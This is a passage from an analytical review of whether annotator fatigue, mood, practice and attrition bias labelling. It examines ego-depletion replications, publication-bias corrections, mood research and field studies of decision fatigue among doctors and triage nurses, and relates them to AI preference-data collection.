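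When a platform groups items by topic, a change of subject can look like a change in the annotator. A run of similar items can also shift someone's standard without tiring them. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next texts seemed more objective and got lower subjectivity scores. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes such shifts as common in subjective tasks and recommends randomising the order to keep similar items apart. Researchers could use topic tags and a record of the preceding items to check whether the same text gets a different label when it follows different items.

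**Labels can shift when the guidelines or models change.** New instructions can change labels immediately, and even the layout of the task matters. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that structuring the task differently changed how many tweets annotators marked as hateful or offensive. The models that write the responses can also change during data collection. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches while developing its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators increasingly called two responses almost equally good or said they were unsure. Meta's explanation was that its models had improved and the responses had become harder to tell apart, although bored annotators might answer the same way.

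Batches of preference data can differ even when the guidelines barely change. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chatbots more engaging, changed its guidelines as little as possible. Its reward models still predicted only about 55 to 60% of the choices in later batches of one kind of preference data and 50 to 55% in another. Guessing would get 50% in both. To separate such changes from the effects of annotator state, researchers need to record the guidelines, interface and model versions behind each label. They should also keep some old pairs of responses in the queue to see whether people judge the same text differently.

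Changing models can also hide a real shift in people's judgments. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Across all votes, the share for "both are bad" rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. But for pairs of models that had not changed, it rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. Voters had become harder to please, but improvements in the models on the site roughly offset this.

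Tiredness is a poor explanation for that rise, because people casting their first recorded vote were also harsher if they arrived later. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to voters' standards rising as AI improved. Visitors wrote their own prompts, so harder questions could have contributed, but controlling for language, subject and difficulty hardly changed the estimate. Voters' choices between answers were steadier. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

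People work faster with practice, which can look like haste. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), labelling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. The three annotators in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds per label in training to under nine by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off, so rushing is not an obvious cause.

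These annotators were students, and the fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. By the seventh batch, they were labelling the same tweet more than 20 days apart on average. Fatigue from labelling, pressure from coursework and the gaps between labels increased together, so the batch averages cannot separate their effects. Timestamps and items with known answers would help. Practice should make annotators faster without making them less accurate, and most of that gain should remain after a night's sleep, while an effect of fatigue should fade with rest.

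When some annotators leave early, late labels come only from those who stay. Suppose half of the annotators are careful and half are careless. Over a session, the careful ones fall from 90% accuracy to 86% and the careless ones from 70% to 66%. If all the careless ones quit before the end, average accuracy rises from 80% to 86% even though everyone got worse. If the careful ones quit instead, the average falls to 66%, a drop of 14 points when each group's accuracy fell by only 4.

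On Stack Exchange, a website where users answer each other's questions, answers written later in a session are more likely to be accepted as the best when all sessions are counted together. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) shows that later answers do worse when only sessions with the same number of answers are compared. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, confirmed this with a method that searches data for such reversals. The overall trend rises because people who write many answers in one session tend to write better ones, and only they reach the later positions. Paid annotators may sort themselves in a similar way. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowdworkers' quality stayed very steady over thousands of tasks, but that those whose usual work fell below the required standard tended to quit.

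To expose this, a dataset needs an identifier for each annotator and the start and end of every session, including abandoned ones. Researchers can then compare each annotator's late labels with their early ones. Grouping sessions by number of items also helps on a site like Stack Exchange, but it can mislead when some labels take longer than others. Glöckner's judge without foresight ends each session with the case that runs over time, which is more likely than the others to be favourable. Sessions of equal size would then show a false rise in favourable decisions at the end, even though the uncensored record shows no trend.

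## What have replications of ego depletion and mood effects shown?

In records of real work, a sorted queue or an early departure can look like fatigue. Experiments avoid the first problem and reduce the second by randomly assigning people a tiring or an easy task. Psychologists have run hundreds of such experiments on ego depletion, and most of the published ones found that people did worse after earlier effort. When many laboratories repeated the test with plans fixed in advance, the effect of a few minutes' effort almost vanished. A 2025 project found a larger effect after half an hour or more of hard effort, which has reopened the debate about what the earlier failures to replicate meant. Effects in mood research have shrunk in a similar way.

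### Radishes and the two-task method

In 1998 Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice sat hungry students in front of fresh cookies, chocolates and a bowl of radishes. Some could eat the sweets, while others could eat only the radishes. Everyone then tried to solve geometric puzzles, not knowing that they had no solution. The students who had eaten radishes gave up after about eight minutes, and those who had eaten sweets after about 19. The researchers concluded that resisting the chocolate had used up some of the self-control that the puzzles required.

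Most later experiments kept this design, in which the first task demands self-control from one group but not the other, and both groups then do the same second task. Because the two tasks differ, boredom with the first can't easily explain why the group that had to use self-control does worse on the second.

*Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, an appendix listing the experiments in a later review, reports 44 participants and a Cohen's d of 1.79 for the 1998 study. If that were the true effect, the average person in the radish group would give up sooner than about 96% of the other group. But with so few participants, the estimate could easily be off by 0.7 in either direction.

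Hagger, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*, combined 83 published studies containing 198 separate tests. The average effect was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.67. By then the idea had spread well beyond psychology. Even Barack Obama said that he had changed his habits to avoid depletion, as Friese, Loschelder and colleagues (2018) recall in *Is Ego Depletion Real?*

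### How missing studies can inflate an average

*Publication bias* occurs when a study's result affects whether it gets published, which distorts the average of published studies. The distortion is worst when samples are small. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results in the expected direction, every published study of that size will report a d of at least about 0.64, even if the true effect is 0.1.

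Evan Carter and Michael McCullough had believed in ego depletion but could not produce it in their own experiments. In *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* (Carter and McCullough, 2014), they searched the 198 tests for signs of missing results.

Of the 198 tests, 151 were statistically significant. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and the tests' average power was between 55 and 63%, depending on the method used to estimate it. Even if the effect was as large as the published studies suggested, only about 109 to 125 of the tests should have been significant. The probability of getting 151 by chance was below one in 10,000.

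They then looked at how the results changed with sample size. Large studies should give more precise estimates than small ones, but not systematically lower ones. Carter and McCullough fitted a line relating each estimate to its standard error, a measure of its imprecision, and extended the line to an imaginary study with no error at all:

*expected d = −0.10 + 2.72 × standard error*

A study of 40 people has a standard error of about 0.32, so the line predicts a d of 0.76. It predicts 0.28 for 200 people and 0.02 for 2,000. The corrected estimate is the line's value at zero standard error, which is −0.10 with an interval from −0.23 to 0.02, so the published record was compatible with no effect.

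This correction is uncertain because it assumes that small studies differ from large ones only in ways that distort the result, but they might also have used more demanding tasks. Carter and McCullough checked one such explanation by splitting the tests by type of second task, and the pattern remained. The method also tends to correct too much when an effect is real. A variant designed for real effects gave an estimate of 0.25, but under the rule they followed, that estimate applies only if the first method finds an effect distinguishable from zero. An older technique, which fills in studies that seem to be missing, reduced the average only to about 0.5.

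Antidepressant trials can be used to test the two-step correction because the US Food and Drug Administration also holds the unpublished results. Together, all 74 registered trials showed an effect of 0.31, while the published ones alone showed 0.41. Applied only to the published trials, the correction gave 0.29, so it came close to the full result and did not eliminate a real effect.

Carter, McCullough and two colleagues later did a new meta-analysis with stricter rules on which studies counted, and included unpublished studies. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test. For other kinds of second task, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

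Defenders answered the charge of missing studies with a calculation from the 2010 review that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments averaging zero to cancel the effect. Carter and McCullough replied that the calculation rests on unrealistic assumptions, including that unpublished studies average zero. If the true effect is zero and journals publish the positive results, the unpublished studies will average less than zero.

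Baumeister argues more convincingly in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that if hundreds of positive findings were luck, there should be just as many lucky findings in the opposite direction, and there are almost none. Suppressing unwelcome results can't by itself explain the positive findings. When there is no effect, about one honest experiment in 40 gives a significant result in the predicted direction, so 151 successes would take some 6,000 experiments.

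But researchers can also produce false positives without hiding any experiments. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated studies with no real effect, in which researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after looking at the results, control for gender and drop a condition. Using all four options together gave a significant result 61% of the time. If half of those results were in the predicted direction, 151 successes would take about 500 experiments, or fewer if there were also a small real effect. Researchers would have little reason to write up a reversed result, because it would look like a failed experiment, though Savani and Job did report in 2017 that initial effort improved later performance in Indian samples. The scarcity of reversed findings could therefore reflect either a real effect or selective reporting.

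### Three tests in many laboratories

Better statistics could not settle what had happened to unpublished studies. New experiments could, provided that researchers committed themselves to reporting every result.

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. Participants first did a computer task in which they responded to words containing the letter "e", and the depletion group had extra rules about when to hold back. Everyone then had to pick out the odd digit in a set while ignoring misleading cues. The effect size was 0.04, with an interval that included zero, compared with 0.62 in the 2010 review that Martin Hagger had led. Hostile experimenters are unlikely to explain the result, because all but one laboratory had predicted a substantial effect, according to *Misguided Effort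 with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016). Only three laboratories found an effect distinguishable from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction.

Dang, Barker and colleagues thought that the first project had used the wrong tasks. For the second, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), they chose a procedure that had given an effect of 0.48 in a preregistered experiment. Participants in the depletion group did a Stroop task, naming the ink colours of 256 colour words, most of them in a mismatched colour, such as "blue" in red. This is hard because people read the word automatically. In the control group, the words and colours always matched. Everyone then did an antisaccade task, in which a flash on one side of the screen draws the eye just before a letter appears briefly on the other side.

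Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants, the depletion group made slightly more errors, a difference of less than two percentage points (d = 0.10). Reaction times showed an effect of the same size. Only one laboratory found a significant difference in errors on its own. This is unsurprising, since Dang and colleagues calculate that a study needs 1,571 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10.

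The third replication, *A Multi-Site Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), let supporters of the theory help choose the tasks. Experts proposed procedures, and the participating laboratories rated them. Kathleen Vohs had long worked with Baumeister on ego depletion, and independent analysts ran the planned tests before she saw the data.

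Twenty of the 36 laboratories had participants cross out every "e" on a page for seven minutes. The depletion group then switched to a rule that depended on nearby vowels, while the control group kept crossing out every "e". Both groups then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen, two of which were impossible to trace. The other 16 laboratories asked people to write about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group had to avoid words containing an "a" or an "n". Both groups then made estimates, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

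The overall effect was 0.06. The Bayes factor was 4.4 in favour of no effect over an effect of around 0.30. The data are therefore moderate evidence against an effect of that size, but much weaker evidence against one of 0.08.

| Study | First task | Second task | Laboratories | Participants | Cohen's d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | Responding to "e" under a rule | Picking out the odd digit | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
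| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | Naming mismatched ink colours | Reading a letter opposite a flash | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | Crossing out "e", or writing without "a" and "n" | Tracing figures, or estimating quantities | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of their participants under rules they had set in advance, most often for making too many errors in the first task (crossing out letters), having a different native language or using a phone. Excluding people for errors is risky because, if the harder version of the task caused more of them, the rule may have removed some of the people who were most tired by it. Including everyone in the analysis raised the effect to 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

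Baumeister complains that the journal's editor made the researchers feature the negative result and bury the positive one in an online supplement. The details are in the supplement, but the abstract reports the figure of 0.08, calls it significant, and adds that the data were about equally likely with or without the expected effect.

Headlines about success and failure exaggerate how much the three projects disagree. Their precision-weighted average effect is about d = 0.07, with an interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.12. Brief effort may well have a real effect, but it is about a ninth of the 2010 figure. At that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen control about 52% of the time. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (2018) also looked for ego depletion in data from Many Labs 3, a separate project, and did not find it.

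An effect can evidently be close to zero even when hundreds of studies have reported it. Ten small studies in which tired annotators labelled differently would be weak evidence of annotator-state bias if nobody knew how many other studies had found no difference, or how many measures each team had tried. A single large study with one measure chosen in advance could be stronger evidence than all ten.

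### Did the first task deplete anyone?

Baumeister and Vohs objected to the 2016 project as soon as it appeared. In the classic letter task, people first get used to crossing out every "e" and then have to override the habit. The computer version left out the first stage, so in their view there was no habit to override. Baumeister says the organisers rejected the procedures he suggested because they wanted a short task that could run on a computer. He argues that depletion is a kind of fatigue, so cutting short the tiring part leaves no depletion to test.

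Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that the rules still made people hold back responses to an "e" under time pressure, and that earlier published experiments had also omitted the habit stage. The task was about as long as those in many studies that had found depletion. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned the task if the result had been positive. That doubt may be justified, but Baumeister and Vohs could still be right about the task.

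Some evidence comes from a *manipulation check*, a question used to test whether the first task put people into the intended state. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pooled data from 2,058 participants in the 2016 project and found that the depletion group reported hardly more fatigue than the control group (d = 0.07, not significant). The depletion group did report more effort, difficulty and frustration, but only its effort ratings were above the middle of the scale. On this evidence, the defenders were right that the task had not made people noticeably tired.

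The same objection is weaker against the later projects. In the 2021 study, the Stroop task raised ratings of difficulty (d = 1.16), effort (d = 0.50) and tiredness (d = 0.26), but performance fell by only d = 0.10. Vohs and colleagues restored the habit stage to the letter task and still found no significant effect on their combined measure of persistence. The depletion group gave up about 27 seconds sooner, after an average of more than 16 minutes, but made about as many attempts as the control group.

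Participants rated writing without "a" or "n" as far more effortful and difficult than ordinary writing, with a d of 3.09, compared with 0.46 for the letter task. If effort drains self-control, the writing task should have caused much more depletion than the letter task, but its effect was, if anything, smaller. The second tasks, which measured depletion, differed in sensitivity, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits poorly with the theory that exerting self-control drains it.

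Defenders of ego depletion can reply that effort differs from fatigue, and that even the writing task may not have tired people much. Across the whole project, there was only moderate evidence that the hard tasks increased fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the study therefore doesn't settle whether the effect exists.

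Both sides have also looked at whether the effect depended on how effortful or tiring people found the first task. In Dang's reanalysis, participants in the depletion group who reported more effort did worse on the second task, while effort made no significant difference in the control group. Baumeister takes this to mean that the replication had "actually sort of worked" where it did deplete people. In the 36-laboratory project, people who reported more fatigue showed more depletion.

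Neither pattern is strong evidence. Effort ratings, but not fatigue ratings, predicted the size of the effect in the 2016 data, and the reverse was true in the later data. An explanation that needs a different rating each time may be fitting noise. The studies also did not randomly assign how tired people felt, and someone who struggles with rules and attention may find the first task exhausting and do badly on the second for the same reason. Vohs and colleagues asked about fatigue only after the second task, so doing badly on it could have made people feel tired. An annotation project that waited until the end of a shift to ask workers how tired they were would have the same problem.

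The claim that failed experiments did not create depletion has a further problem. If worse performance is the only sign of depletion, no experiment could count against the theory. Researchers need to choose a measure of the depleted state beforehand, and it must not depend on the result.

### Longer and harder effort

If the defenders are right about strength, longer and harder first tasks should have larger effects, which can be tested. Baumeister argues that no laboratory task produces exhaustion like that of an officer who has slept for two hours and must keep making decisions that will send soldiers to their deaths.

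Baumeister and his colleagues have changed the theory, which originally held that self-control ran out like fuel. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) suggest instead that the brain monitors its energy and cuts back before it runs out. They revised the theory in response to experiments in which a good incentive restored tired people's performance. The change brings it closer to its main rival, Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel's 2012 proposal that effort makes people less willing to keep exerting themselves. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a depleted person who performs well may have drawn on a reserve.

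Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Strong effort manipulations reduce response caution*, used a more demanding first task in four preregistered studies with 686 participants. Each participant did both the hard and the easy version, so differences between people could not distort the comparison. Participants then did a Stroop task, and the researchers analysed the answers with a model that treats a decision as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold. After the hard task, people's thresholds were lower, so they responded on less evidence. They did not take in information more slowly, and they were no worse at overriding the habit of reading the word.

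This result is more suggestive for annotation than a general loss of self-control would be. An annotator with a lower threshold might choose between two long replies after skimming the first paragraph of each. That would cause more mistakes and could favour replies that make a good first impression. But Lin and colleagues did not test judgments of text.

Some experiments have used much longer manipulations. In *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) measured performance on a well-learned task before and after an hour of continuous Stroop practice. Dang and colleagues describe the effects of manipulations lasting an hour or more as medium to large, citing this study and one that Baumeister co-wrote. By contrast, Garrison, Finley and Schmeichel found an effect size of 0.20 in two preregistered experiments with over 1,000 participants and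 a short writing task.

The best evidence for ego depletion came in October 2025. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people do a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 participants, in laboratories and online, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and varied between samples by little more than chance would produce. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect was above 700.

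An effect of 0.33 is about half the 2010 estimate but more than four times the combined result of the three earlier projects. Baumeister says the new study should settle the case, and counts the four projects as two complete and two partial successes. That tally leaves out the size of the effects. The 2021 project by Dang's group, which he counts as a complete success, found a d of 0.10.

Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the new result but denies that it rescues the old ones. Researchers have known for over a century that long mental effort tires people. What made ego depletion new was the claim that a few minutes of resisting cookies could drain a special resource, and Inzlicht thinks that the failed replications still stand against that claim. The many published findings about brief depletion and decision-making, prejudice or impulse buying would each need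 testing again from scratch. (Inzlicht has worked with Dang on a paper about methods, and says so.)

Inzlicht's argument is stronger. An effect that appears after 40 minutes does not show that earlier researchers were measuring it after five. But the failed replications don't prove that tired annotators label as well as rested ones, because labelling sessions often last for hours. The 2025 result makes some decline from sustained effort more plausible, but it comes from a fast test of holding back a key press, and annotators can usually slow down, reread a reply or take a break.

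### Lapses of attention

Research that never depended on ego depletion provides better evidence that long work and lost sleep impair people. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Many later experiments have found a similar decline in detection during long, monotonous tasks with rare signals.

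Sleep loss has a clear effect on simple attention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles and found a large increase, of 0.78 standard deviations, in lapses (very late or missing responses). The effect on reasoning accuracy was only 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Losing a night's sleep therefore seems more likely to make an annotator miss a sentence than to change how well they reason about one they have read.

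The effect of inattention on the labels depends on the task. When comparing two replies, an annotator who has stopped paying attention chooses roughly at random, provided that the platform shuffles which reply appears on the left. Suppose attentive annotators choose the warmer reply 70% of the time. If their attention lapses on one comparison in ten, the rate falls to 68%. Lapses move the rate towards 50%, but they cannot reverse a preference or create one where none existed.

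Searching for rare items is different because a lapse usually leaves the default label in place. An annotator who scans hundreds of ordinary posts for a few threats will mostly err by missing threats. If the annotator missed them at the rates in Mackworth's experiment, the late labels would identify about 14% fewer threats than the early ones, and a model trained on them would learn that some threats are acceptable. These errors run in a consistent direction because the task counts no response as "no threat", so they can occur without any change in the annotator's standards. People who find few targets also tend to become more reluctant to report one, which would add to the misses even in an alert annotator.

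Lapses in attention could also bias comparisons in one direction if inattentive annotators fall back on a shortcut, such as picking the longer reply. The research on attention does not establish that they do, so someone would have to measure this in the annotation task itself.

### Mood as information

The hypothesis about distressed annotators relies on a different idea, that feelings from one source affect judgments about something else. *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) provided the classic evidence for this idea. In one experiment, interviewers telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather.

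Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their current feelings as information. When asked about their whole life, they use their mood at that moment as a shortcut. A question about the weather gives them another explanation for a low mood, so they stop counting it as evidence about their lives. An annotator who felt low might similarly take the feeling as a sign that a reply was cold.

The telephone experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and its result has not held up well. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2017) reports nine replications of this line of research, each with between 118 and 401 people. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) matched survey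 answers from over a million Americans to local weather records and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction.

Disgust is closer to what moderators and safety annotators experience. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers provoked disgust with something irrelevant, such as a bad smell, and asked people to judge moral wrongs. Disgust made the judgments harsher (d = 0.11), but after a correction for publication bias, the effect was −0.01.

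Mood could still affect annotation despite these results. Most people have thought about whether they are happy with their lives, so a passing mood may not change their answer, but few have a settled opinion about which of two chatbot greetings is better. Laboratory mood inductions are also mild and short, so they provide little evidence about someone who has read accounts of abuse every day for a month. As with ego depletion, studies of a weak manipulation can neither rule out the effect of a strong one nor provide evidence for it.

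Part of Schwarz and Clore's theory, if correct, counts against the annotator hypothesis. The theory predicts that people discount a feeling once they know its source, and an annotator who has just read a description of self-harm knows why they feel bad. A vague low mood that has built up over weeks would be more likely to affect their judgments.

A bad mood could also lower scores without changing preferences. In the 1983 experiments, people in a bad mood judged one thing, their own lives, more negatively. An annotator in a bad mood might likewise take two points off both replies. That would affect data in which people score replies one at a time, but in a comparison the better reply would still win. The hypothesis requires distress to make warm replies more attractive relative to brisk ones, which neither the original mood experiments nor their replications tested.

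## Does decision fatigue appear in records of real work?

Laboratory sessions rarely last much longer than an hour, but nurses, doctors and judges make decisions all day. Many researchers have looked for decision fatigue in the records of such work, and most report finding it. They usually compare early decisions with late ones, but changes in the patients or defendants over the day may also explain a difference. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) by comparing decisions made at the same hour by nurses near the end of a shift and nurses who had just started, and found no clear difference. Their results rule out large effects in that job, but the evidence against small ones is weaker than the paper suggests.

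### Decisions that change over the day

In 2014, Linder and colleagues reported that primary care doctors prescribed antibiotics more often as their shift went on. In 2019, Persson and colleagues found that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic booked operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but only about 20% of the last. The same year, Allan and colleagues found that 150 nurses on a medical helpline made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break.

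Researchers usually explain such results by saying that the choice that becomes more common later is the easier one. Writing a prescription is quicker than explaining why a cold doesn't need antibiotics, and sending a caller to urgent care is safer than ruling out a serious illness. These explanations are plausible, but Andersson and colleagues point out that one is easy to find after seeing which way the decisions moved. They also note that few studies in the field had a preregistered plan or tested their findings on new data.

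Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, made the idea easier to test by predicting opposite trends for different drugs. They expected doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) as they tired, because patients often ask for these and refusing takes effort. They expected fewer prescriptions for statins and osteoporosis drugs, because the doctor has to think of these and persuade the patient to take them.

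The data covered 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian doctors. After a doctor had seen 15 more patients, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic were 8.7% higher, while the odds were about a fifth lower for statins and a quarter lower for osteoporosis drugs. Opioid prescribing did not change significantly, and benzodiazepine prescribing became slightly less common, although decision fatigue should have made it more common. So three of the five predictions were correct. The same three trends appeared in a second set of records from 2000 to 2003.

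The second set makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the same booking habits could produce the same trends in both periods. A retired patient may book a morning appointment to review heart medication, while someone who wakes up with a fever gets whatever slot is left. Maier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and several other characteristics, but not for the reason for the visit. The latest positions also come only from the busiest doctors. Doctors recorded about 15 consultations a day on average, so the rise in antibiotics from 10% of first consultations to 16.6% of fortieth ones partly compares different doctors. (The regression reduces this second problem by allowing for each doctor's usual rate of prescribing.)

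*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2 million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits between 8 and 9 a.m. and in 8.0% between 4 and 5 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend, unlike in Linder's study.

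Gutman and colleagues suggest that tired doctors refuse sick leave because that spares them from weighing a soldier's needs against the unit's. But granting leave could just as well be the easy way to end a visit, and then fatigue should have made it more common. The patients may also have differed by time of day, since a soldier who wakes up ill will probably go to the clinic in the morning. The researchers allowed for differences between doctors when they plotted the trends, but they compared the hours without adjusting for how ill the patients were.

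Fatigue might also build up over several days. In *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025) followed 43 hospital doctors through 1,306 working days and looked for five kinds of event that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that work against each other. Each additional consecutive workday raised the odds of an event by an estimated 2%, with an interval from 4.5% lower to 9% higher, but each additional patient on a given day raised the odds by 10.7%.

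A doctor with more patients has more opportunities for something to go wrong, even if every decision is as good as before, so the second result may not be the warning about workload that Kruer and colleagues see in it. At least one event occurred on 22.8% of days, and doctors typically saw 13 patients a day. If each patient carries the same independent risk, that risk is about 2%, and a fourteenth patient raises the odds of an event that day by about 9%. Almost all of the reported increase could therefore come from counting events per day instead of per patient.

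The order in which analysts work also confounds the best-known evidence from finance. Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019) examined 605,835 forecasts of company earnings. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026) report in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* that the study found analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day, and that they dealt with important firms first. A late forecast is therefore more likely to concern a firm the analyst considers less important, and that firm might have received less attention even early in the day.

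### Two shifts at the same hour

The Swedish study used records from 1177, a national telephone service for medical advice. A nurse talks to the caller and rates how urgently they need to see someone, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". The median call lasts less than seven minutes, and a nurse takes about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours. Two of the researchers, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had helped write the 2019 study that reported an effect among surgeons.

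The researchers first explored a pilot set of 203,100 judgments from 2019 and 2020 freely to find fair comparisons. They then wrote exact rules for which calls to include and how to analyse them. The journal accepted this plan as a Registered Report in May 2024. The researchers got access to the records from the autumns of 2021 and 2022 only after that, so they could not have adjusted the rules to suit those calls.

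The team predicted that tired nurses would gather less information during a call and rely more on what they already expected. If so, tired nurses should more often give their usual rating, meaning the one each nurse gave most often for that type of problem, such as chest pain. They should also rate calls as more urgent on average, because a high rating is a safe choice when a nurse hasn't ruled out something serious.

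The main comparison relied on staggered shifts. In the early afternoon, some nurses are close to going home while others have just arrived, and both groups receive calls in a nearly random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Most nurses worked both kinds of shift, and the analysis adjusted for each nurse's usual ratings. It also adjusted for the half-hour in which each call arrived, so any change in the callers during the afternoon affected both groups.

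A second comparison used calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only nurses who took at least five calls on each side of the break, with no more than five minutes between calls. The mix of patients could still change over such a period, but much less than between morning and night.

The paper's headline figure is 231,076 calls, but the strict rules left only 9,648 of them, about 4%, for the main test of urgency. The other tests used fewer.

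| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Nurses | Estimate (95% interval) | Published Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Usual rating | 6,158 | 135 | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency | 9,648 | 143 | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | Usual rating | 2,779 | 73 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
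| Before a break against after | Urgency | 3,794 | 75 | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

An odds ratio above 1 or a positive d would fit decision fatigue. The estimates were slightly in that direction for the shift comparisons and in the opposite direction for the break comparisons, but all four intervals included the value for no difference. The same tests had also favoured no effect in the pilot data.

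The researchers also looked at call length, without predicting whether fatigue would make calls longer or shorter. Calls were slightly longer just before a break than after it (d = 0.05) but slightly shorter at the end of a shift than at the start (d = −0.05). Someone who chose an explanation after seeing the results could have counted both as evidence of fatigue, since a tired nurse might need more time to take in the same information or might stop asking questions sooner.

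### What the clock would have suggested

Andersson and colleagues would have found the effect they expected if they had used time of day as a proxy for fatigue, as many earlier studies did. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight, and the large number of calls would have made this trend look convincing.

A change in who calls can produce such a trend. Suppose 15 of every 100 daytime callers need immediate help. At night, those 15 still call, but 30 of the other 85 wait for their local clinic to open. The urgent share is then 15 out of 70, or 21%, although no nurse has changed their standards. Andersson and colleagues also suspect that clinic opening hours and the mix of problems explain their trend, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

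Between 1:30 and 4 p.m., the period that the shift comparison covered, average urgency ratings rose by 0.18 points from the first half-hour to the last, after adjusting for which shift a nurse was on. If two more hours of work had caused that rise, nurses who were six hours further into their shift should have rated calls about half a point higher. They rated them only 0.07 points higher, so something about the afternoon calls themselves better explains the rise.

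Counting calls instead of hours doesn't separate fatigue from time of day, because a nurse's twentieth call usually comes later in the day than the fifth. Annotation projects could separate the two by copying the overlapping shifts. If annotators start at different times and a platform sends them random items from one queue, researchers can compare someone in their sixth hour with someone in their first while both are seeing the same kinds of item. A change in the queue at 3 p.m. would then affect both annotators.

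### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

Andersson and colleagues emphasise that all four Bayes factors were above 22 in favour of no effect. But a Bayes factor depends on the *prior*, here the range of effects that the fatigue hypothesis predicts before anyone sees the data. If the hypothesis predicts very large effects, a small observed effect counts heavily against it, even if a version that predicts smaller effects would have predicted the result well.

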